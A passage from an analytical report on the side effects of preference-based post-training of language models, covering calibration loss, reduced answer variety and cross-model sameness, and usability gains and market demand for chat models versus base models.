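The loss on general knowledge tests is probably no longer serious. The worst drops in 2022 came from reinforcement learning without any pretraining text, and OpenAI repaired most of them in the same paper. Shifts of three points or less, in both directions, are smaller than the gap between Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model and Hermes 3, rivals built on the same base model. These tests also cover only part of what people use a model for. Only about 18% of the customer prompts that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT were classification or question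 answering.

Safety training for reasoning models is a more serious worry. Buyers who use a model for difficult mathematics or science would probably notice a seven-point loss, and a rival could avoid it by skipping the safety training. But the loss on GPQA ranged from 1 to 23 points depending on the model and the data, so a developer whose model loses 20 points should probably change the data before concluding that safety requires a large loss.

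## Loss of calibration

Hu and colleagues found that post-training barely changed the knowledge scores of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models but made the models much more confident. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma-3 models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can mean the probability it puts on that answer, the confidence it states in words or numbers, or how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

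When the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, researchers can read its probability directly from the model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured agreement among a model's answers by sampling 50 for each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, in whatever words, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

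On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model assigns to an answer nearly matches the agreement among its samples, because a model that gives B a probability of 0.7 will write B in about 70% of samples. The two measures diverge when the model answers in its own words. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then split the probability, so the probability of either text understates how sure the model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's stated confidence can differ from both measures.

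Researchers have found that models' probabilities, agreement and stated confidence are all worse calibrated after post-training. The evidence that preference training is partly responsible is fairly good for the first two, but mostly indirect for stated confidence.

### Early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's language models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with solved examples in the prompt. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

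The versions trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated. Anthropic's training had no supervised fine-tuning stage, so this is unusually direct evidence about the effect of human feedback. But a simple temperature adjustment, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule, made these versions fairly well calibrated on several tests. The training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence while preserving information about which answers were more likely to be right.

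OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration curves from before and after post-training. These curves plot how often the model's answers are right against how confident it was, so perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that post-training damages calibration even when accuracy improves.

A chat model that is worse calibrated than its own base model can still be better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers at a similar confidence. A customer upgrading from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have seen calibration improve, however much of it GPT-4 had lost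 in post-training.

### Before and after in newer models

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
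| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.51. The chat version of Gemma-3-27B answered less than half of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 96%. The tilting formula predicts this pattern.

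Post-training can worsen calibration even when it improves accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 54% to 63% but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.02 to 0.33.

Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers showing which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Base models don't, so the template might cause some of the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the template from that of training by testing six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families in three versions: the base model, the chat model without its template, and the chat model with it. They used MMLU, the easier four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

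| Average of six models | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Chat model, no template | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Chat model with template | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Post-training therefore accounts for most of the loss of calibration, and the template adds a little. The loss differs widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the template, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Hu and colleagues call the loss an apparently inherent side effect of current methods, but since it varies this much, it probably depends a good deal on the training recipe and the model.

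### Which stage does the damage

Neither of these comparisons isolates human feedback. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Based on agreement among samples, the DPO version was clearly the worst calibrated.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning penalise a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Treating each question as a choice between its favourite answer and everything else, its average loss is

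$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Suppose a model is 70% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. If it lowered its confidence to 60%, its average log loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should make an improvement this simple, so a model trained on this loss should end up roughly calibrated. A reward for preferred answers doesn't encourage calibration in this way, because lowering confidence from 70% to 60% would not generally increase the reward.

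The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city but hard when it requires a long calculation. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered maths questions directly but underconfident when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. A buyer who switched to a base model for its calibration could lose that advantage on problems that need written reasoning.

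Part of this explanation is still conjecture, since only one of its three steps has a full proof. It also doesn't rule out a well-calibrated chat model. According to the abstract, reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration, but the claim in the body of the paper is only that it can. The weaker claim fits the results better, because many but not all of the chat models were miscalibrated.

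Other studies suggest that preference training isn't the only cause of poor calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured LLaMA-7B separately after instruction tuning and after RLHF, and according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it found that instruction tuning and synthetic data were the main causes. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers is also known to worsen calibration, and notes that this kind of training treats a confident wrong answer the same as an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains by guessing. So a developer who dropped human feedback but kept training on checkable tasks could still end up with an overconfident model.

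Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead because it depends on how the question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and found the chat model more sensitive to paraphrasing. Such a model may give the same answer 50 times to one wording and a different answer to another, so repeating a single prompt can make it look more certain than it is.

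### Stated confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also prompted their models to state their confidence, both as a percentage and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The chat models, used with their templates, were worse calibrated than their base models in all six pairs and on both scales. For percentages, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the chat models.

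These figures exaggerate the miscalibration a user would see. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was, even for options it would never have chosen. A model that always replied "90%" would get an ECE of 0.65 on this test, because only one option in four is right. But if its own choices were right 90% of the time, a user who saw only those choices would find it perfectly calibrated.

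The confidence that models assigned to the four options should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for it. When they presented the same answers as the user's, the totals fell to between 135% and 243%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias and was 8–22 percentage points more confident in answers presented as its own. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to get a less inflated estimate.

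*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities. This can be true even if chat models are less calibrated than base models, because the paper compared two signals from the same chat models. Post-training may damage both signals and still leave stated confidence more useful. However, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later found that stated confidence also tends to be too high.

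Leng and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct link between human feedback and stated confidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng's team found that reward models often score confident-sounding answers higher, whether or not the answers are correct. Training against such a reward model would teach a chat model to sound sure.

### Why the same models can pass one test and fail another

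Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found no general calibration cost from post-training. Their task was to sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as "alarm query". Of eight base and chat pairs, three were better calibrated after post-training:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Brier, base | Brier, chat |
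|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 | 0.189 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 | 0.228 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.157 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.380 | 0.448 | 0.324 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 | 0.188 | 0.251 |

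The average ECE was 0.21 both before and after. Two of the three models that improved, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, are also in Hu and colleagues' table, where post-training made their ECE much worse. The disagreement must therefore come from the tests.

The most likely explanation is the answer format. Ganesh and colleagues let the models write the category freely and used the probability of the whole text as the measure of confidence. Suppose a base model is 90% sure that a request is about setting an alarm, but puts 50% on writing "alarm set" and 40% on writing "set alarm". Its answer of "alarm set" will be right 90% of the time but have a measured confidence of 50%. If post-training teaches it to always use the requested wording, the measured confidence rises to 90% and the calibration error disappears, although the model's judgement hasn't changed.

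Llama-3.1-8B's score supports this. The base model was right 69% of the time, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.31. The measured ECE was 0.396, so the base model was underconfident on at least some requests. Post-training has no such error to correct on a lettered test, where each option is one token.

Whether calibration appears to improve also depends on the metric. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell by more than half, but its Brier score got slightly worse because its accuracy dropped from 69% to 62%. Pythia-1.4B, a small base model in the same study, was right only 3% of the time but had one of the best ECEs of the 41 models tested, 0.032, because its confidence was equally low.

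A test's difficulty also affects ECE. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE doubles if its error rate doubles on a harder test. The chat version of Gemma-3-27B had an ECE of 0.48 on MMLU-Pro (52% error rate) and 0.25 on MMLU (26% error rate). It was probably close to certain on both tests.

Researchers also differ in which probabilities they count. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their MMLU calibration scores cover all four options, not just the chosen one. Counted that way, a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would score only 0.21. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time, but they report 0.42 for it, so the published scores probably cover only the chosen answers. Such differences make it risky to compare the size of a loss across papers, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

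Ganesh and colleagues show that post-training leaves calibration unharmed in some uses. Their results are weaker evidence about how it affects a model's underlying judgement, because their confidence measure mixes judgement with wording. The models in these pairs were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, given the sample of 500 requests.

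### Who notices

The loss matters most to people who act on a model's probabilities. Suppose a company sends out answers automatically when the model is at least 80% confident and passes the rest to its staff. With a calibrated model, at least 80% of the automatic answers would be right. With a chat model that averages 96% confidence and 48% accuracy, at least 79% of questions would be answered automatically, and at best about 60% of those answers would be right. Most of the model's wrong answers would therefore go out without staff review.

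The company could choose a new threshold by testing the model on examples with known answers. It might find that only answers above 99% confidence are reliable enough. This works if the model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it doesn't change if training inflates every confidence without changing their order. The company would have to pay for labelled examples, probably for each new task.

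Loss of calibration is also a problem for developers of automated agents when a program uses confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. Forecasters can notice it too, because they can eventually compare their probabilities with what happened, although chat models' forecasts may err by being too close to 50%.

Most users see only a model's text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to make many users switch to a competitor.

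Careful buyers can't easily compare products on calibration either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that none of the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reported it. A buyer who needs this information has to measure it, and if the seller doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the buyer has to rely on the confidence the model states or pay for repeated samples.

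## Loss of variety in answers

A chat model that answers a question the same way 49 times out of 50 is overconfident if that answer is often wrong. When the request is for a slogan, no single answer is correct, but a user who asks again gets almost nothing new. This loss of variety can occur within one model, when repeated requests produce near-copies, and also between models, when products from different developers give such similar answers that switching doesn't help.

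### Variety worth having

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from bad answers, so a fair comparison has to measure quality as well as variety, as the benchmark NoveltyBench does.

A simple way to compare the variety of two models' answers is to count only the distinct answers that are good enough to use. Suppose a base model writes ten slogans, of which nine are different but only three are usable, while a chat model writes ten usable slogans that express only five ideas. The base model has more distinct slogans, but the chat model has more distinct usable ones. With 50 slogans each, the base model might come out ahead, with 12 usable ideas to the chat model's six. But someone would have to read all 50 slogans to find those 12, so most users would probably still be better off with the chat model.

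Researchers who measure quality at scale usually rely on reward models or language-model judges, whose scores favor some kinds of answers over others. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and judges matched the average human rating less well when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. The weaker match for answers of similar quality is partly a statistical effect, because errors in the scores matter more when the true differences are small. Even so, a quality filter based on these scores could discard an unusual answer that half its readers would love.

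### Base and chat models compared

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of training methods, found that models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike their training data better than supervised models did, but produced less varied outputs. A developer who gave up RLHF to keep the variety might therefore lose some of that robustness.

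West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where predictability is a direct handicap. They compared Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. In the simplest test, they asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own chat version gave it most of the time. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training strengthened an existing bias.

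The models also played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors, and a hiding game in which an opponent searches one place per round. Scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. These are the results for the 70B models:

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
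| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused more of the loss of variety in hide and seek, while DPO caused more of it in rock paper scissors. Tülu's final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, had little effect.

These losses are close to a worst case, because the opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities before each move and played the best reply. Few real opponents could do that. Also, anyone who needs a random number can get one from ordinary software.

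The poetry test is closer to something people might pay for. For each of four topics, West and Potts took five poems from the base model and five from each of two chat models, then had paid raters compare random pairs. The raters judged a base-model poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. In overall preference, a base-model poem came first on one topic, but the base model's poems had the worst median rank, 10.5 out of 15.

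Four contests are too few to establish much. Picking a single winner also favours a model whose poems vary widely in quality, since it needs only one excellent poem in five. West and Potts defend this by arguing that people judge art by its best examples. This test may suit a poet looking for raw material, but someone who asks once for a birthday verse gets something nearer the model's average.

### Which stage removes the variety

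In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, followed two lines of models through their training stages. For each model, Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and grouped answers whose spelling overlapped enough. The main measure is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

| Line of models | Stage | Questions with one distinct answer | Average distinct answers out of 10 |
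|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, from Mistral-7B | Base | 0% | 9.28 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, from Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0% | 9.46 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 9.02 |
| | DPO and checkable tasks | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause and that the size of the loss depends on the training recipe. The first conclusion rests on very few questions, since the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% in questions with a single answer is a rise from three questions to eight. In the last column, supervised fine-tuning removed 0.65 distinct answers from the Zephyr line and DPO removed 0.62, so the two stages reduced variety by about the same amount.

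Token entropy, a third measure, did fall most after DPO. It is the spread of a model's probabilities over the next token, and in the Zephyr line it fell from 1.18 to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.78 after DPO. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level variety and whole-answer variety differently. Which stage appears to reduce variety most therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

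A single measure of variety can be misleading. With the Tülu 3 recipe, the 8B model lost almost no variety on Liu's questions, but its score in West and Potts's hide and seek fell from 33.8 to −55.2. A recipe can leave the wording of factual answers varied and still make the model's choices easy to predict.

Qwen3-14B lost much more variety than Zephyr. From its base version to its chat version, the share of questions on which it gave only one distinct answer rose from 1% to 28.5%, and its average number of distinct answers fell from 9.26 to 3.58. There is no public checkpoint between the two versions, so nobody outside the company can tell which training stage was responsible.

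All these rates depend heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a single distinct answer on 1% of questions when Liu grouped answers by spelling. When Liu used embeddings to group them by meaning, on 50 of the questions, the rate was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. Requiring slightly more similarity to group two answers cut those rates to 14% and 52%.

Liu treats the high rates from both embedding models as confirmation. However, the two models' counts of distinct answers per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they did not consistently identify the same questions as having lost variety. The spelling-based figures also contain an error. Raising the similarity needed to group two answers can only split groups, so the share of single-answer questions should not rise, yet the reported share rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3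 to 0.5.

The single-answer rate also depends on the length limit. When Liu raised the limit for Qwen3-14B from 40 to 200 tokens, the rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. The finding that training reduces variety is still believable, since Karouzos and colleagues also found losses at both the supervised and DPO stages. But Liu's percentages are not reliable enough to compare with those of other papers.

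### Why people's preferences narrow the answers

Human-feedback training shifts a model toward answers that earn more reward, which narrows the range of answers it gives. Variety can also fall when all the answers are equally good, if people prefer text that feels familiar.

Zhang and colleagues set out and tested this explanation in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), and call it typicality bias. Suppose raters reward an answer for its quality, q, plus a bonus for being typical. The starting model's own probability is a reasonable measure of how typical a text is, so the reward becomes q + α log π_ref, where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the reward-tilting formula gives

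$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With no bias, the exponent on the old probability is 1. Any positive bias raises it above 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. For example, if three equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a bias of 0.5 and a drift penalty β of 0.25 give an exponent of 3. Training then cubes the old probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 62% to 36%.

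According to Liu, Zhang's team measured a drop in variety from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO. The drop is consistent with typicality bias, but the ordinary reward tilt would also produce one. To separate the two, researchers need preference data on equally good answers that differ in how typical they are.

West and Potts's poetry ratings give some indirect support to the idea that raters prefer familiar text. Raters' preferences correlated at 0.34 with how pleasant they found a poem and at −0.08 with how original they found it. But a pleasant poem isn't necessarily familiar, and an original one can easily be bad.

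It is also debatable whether this should count as a bias, since a reader who wants a tax rule explained may be right to prefer conventional wording. The problem arises because labellers compare single answers and the reward model then scores each answer separately, so a model loses no reward for giving everyone the same slogan. A labeller can like that slogan every time it appears, but a user who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones.

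### Sameness between models

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known study of whether different models give the same answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models each answer every request 50 times. They measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

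Some of the models' answers overlapped word for word. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their 1,250 answers compared it to a river. A smaller group of answers were versions of "time is a weaver".

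Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these results show. They collected answers to the time prompt from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' wider set and had a language model label each metaphor. The river appeared in 90.2% of answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. They conclude that the answers have one dominant image and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. This corrects the earlier description but gives little reason to think the models are more imaginative. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it exaggerates how alike the answers are in general.

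Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, although they say it isn't a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score far higher, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8.

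In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. So the models repeat ideas, but much less than a comparison with unrelated prompts would suggest.

Neither paper has a usable human baseline. A group of human writers might well compare time to a river too, as people have since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models and left the results out.

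### How much of the sameness comes from human feedback

Narrowing each model's range of answers doesn't by itself make models alike, but it can when they already favour the same answer. Suppose two base models both give the same three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They agree 38% of the time. If each developer's training then raises the most likely answer to 0.88 and lowers the others to 0.07 and 0.05, they agree 78% of the time.

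Suppose instead that the second model gives the first answer a probability of 0.3 and the second answer 0.5, so the two models' most likely answers differ. Before training, the models agree 34% of the time. If training makes each model's most likely answer even more likely, agreement falls to about 13%. If both developers' raters reward the first answer, as in the earlier example, agreement rises to about 68%.

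If different models give the same answers, they must share either the answers they favoured before feedback training or their raters' tastes. Human feedback can supply the shared tastes, and it amplifies any favourites the models already share. Those favourites probably come largely from the training data. In West and Potts's test, 7 was the most common number even before post-training, and the river metaphor is very common in the human text from which base models learn.

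Developers also train models on one another's output. The makers of Tülu 3, for example, used synthetic text from GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models tended to be especially similar to models outside their own family, as one would expect if other developers had trained on GPT text. They suggest shared data sources and synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open. A direct test would compare the similarity among several developers' base models with the similarity among their chat versions.

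Most sellers' models share this loss of variety, so none of them loses much business because of it. But it leaves room for a newcomer whose model gives different answers, as in Raghavan's model of competition.

### When repeated answers hide errors

Some systems detect errors by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. One version, called semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. If ten answers fall into five groups of two, the score is high and the system can send the question to a person. If all ten fall into one group, the score is zero.

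Disagreement between sampled answers can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time. Suppose a chat model answers each of 100 questions ten times, never changes its answer to a question, and gets 30 questions wrong. Every question gets a disagreement score of zero, so the score can't separate the 30 wrong answers from the 70 correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. More samples won't help unless they produce a different answer.

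In Liu's largest test, on 790 questions, 40% fell into this category when answers were grouped by spelling and 79% when they were grouped by meaning. Token entropy did a little better on the spelling-based 40%, with an AUROC of 0.60. It can be computed from a single answer because it uses the probabilities the model produces while writing. Those probabilities can be spread across different wordings, and sometimes across different facts, even if the model makes the same claim every time.

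Token entropy and semantic entropy were both of little use on these questions, with AUROCs of 0.60 and about 0.55 across all 790. On school-level mathematics problems, token entropy reached 0.72, but simply flagging the longest answers reached 0.85.

These results don't show that post-training broke a check that used to work. When answers were grouped by spelling, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave more than nine distinct answers out of ten on average, so the check would have flagged nearly every question. Grouping by meaning might have made disagreement among the base model's answers more informative, since Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on that measure when they answered directly. Liu reports how varied the base model's answers were, but not whether disagreement among them predicted errors.

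The failure of disagreement-based checks does the most harm when a seller hides its model's token probabilities. Liu advises buyers to sample ten answers per question and to distrust these checks if all ten answers fall into a single group for more than 5% of questions. The test is sensible, but the 5% limit means little until the buyer has chosen how to group the answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct would pass easily with one of Liu's methods and fail badly with the other.

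## Usability gains and the market's preference for chat models

A developer that gave up human-feedback training to keep its model calibrated and its answers varied would also give up a large gain in usability. The best evidence for that gain comes from people who compared answers side by side. What people buy is also evidence, but harder to interpret.

### What raters preferred in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare InstructGPT's answers with those of other models, using prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. These are the results for models with 175 billion parameters:

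| InstructGPT compared with | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

To give GPT-3 a fair chance in the second comparison, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before the customer's request, and the team used whichever text earned the higher reward. In log odds, the scale that reward models use, a preference of 85% is 1.73 and one of 71% is 0.90. So a good prompt closed about half of the gap, but InstructGPT still won easily.

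The third comparison is the most informative about human feedback, because both models had learned from demonstrations but only InstructGPT had also learned from rankings. The last two comparisons suggest that training on exam-like tasks was no substitute for human feedback. The team used about a million examples from each collection of these tasks, but about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which such collections cover poorly.

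In the paper's best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. GPT-3 has about 135 times as many parameters, and the computing needed to write each word rises roughly in proportion. By Leike's measure, which expresses a performance loss as the extra computing needed to make up for it, the alignment tax on these prompts was about −99%.

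This doesn't mean that human feedback is worth a 135-fold increase in size for every purpose. A larger model knows more, and the small InstructGPT gave slightly fewer true and informative answers on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of its own size. It probably won against the largest GPT-3 because that model so often failed to attempt the task. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, the largest GPT-3 answered about half the time, but in one sample it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped.

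On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT models also made things up less often, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3.

OpenAI had selected the labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers, and they were not the customers who had written the prompts. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often. The prompts also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports, without giving a percentage, that most of the customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

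### Chat products in late 2026

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Three years earlier it had 100 million weekly users, according to the timeline in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports about a billion monthly users each for two competing chat products, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, but warns that monthly counts are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count.

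OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. More than 11,900 of Anthropic's customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

Some of this money comes from customers who want something other than an assistant. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

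It is tempting to treat these figures as proof that the costs of human feedback don't matter. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Buyers could use base models instead of chat models.
2. Nearly all of them use chat models.
3. What separates the two is human-feedback training.
4. Buyers choose what is better for them.
5. So the gains from human-feedback training exceed its costs.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument based on what developers do. All major laboratories use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, so it probably helps them compete. The post adds that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model.

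### Could buyers choose a base model?

In 2022, OpenAI sold GPT-3 and InstructGPT through the same API, so the customers Leike describes could choose between models of similar size. OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default, which must have steered some of them, but developers who wanted the base model only had to change the model name in their code.

Most buyers no longer have that choice. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last available model of its family not trained with reinforcement learning. Because davinci-002 is from the GPT-3 generation, a customer who prefers a 2026 chat model does so mostly because of three years of progress. OpenAI never made GPT-4's base model generally available for sale.

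The alternative is a base model with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but most buyers can't easily turn one into a working service. Such a model may also be influenced by other models' post-training. The same paper points out that newer base models may have learned partly from text written by other language models, and treats davinci-002 as cleaner for this reason.

The lack of strong base models on sale suggests that demand for them is small compared with demand for chat models, but not that it is close to zero. A developer has to make a base model anyway and could offer it at little extra cost, so if many customers wanted one, someone would probably sell it. But developers have other reasons to hold base models back. A base model has no trained refusals, so it would be easier to misuse, and the seller would be blamed.

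### What the downloads show

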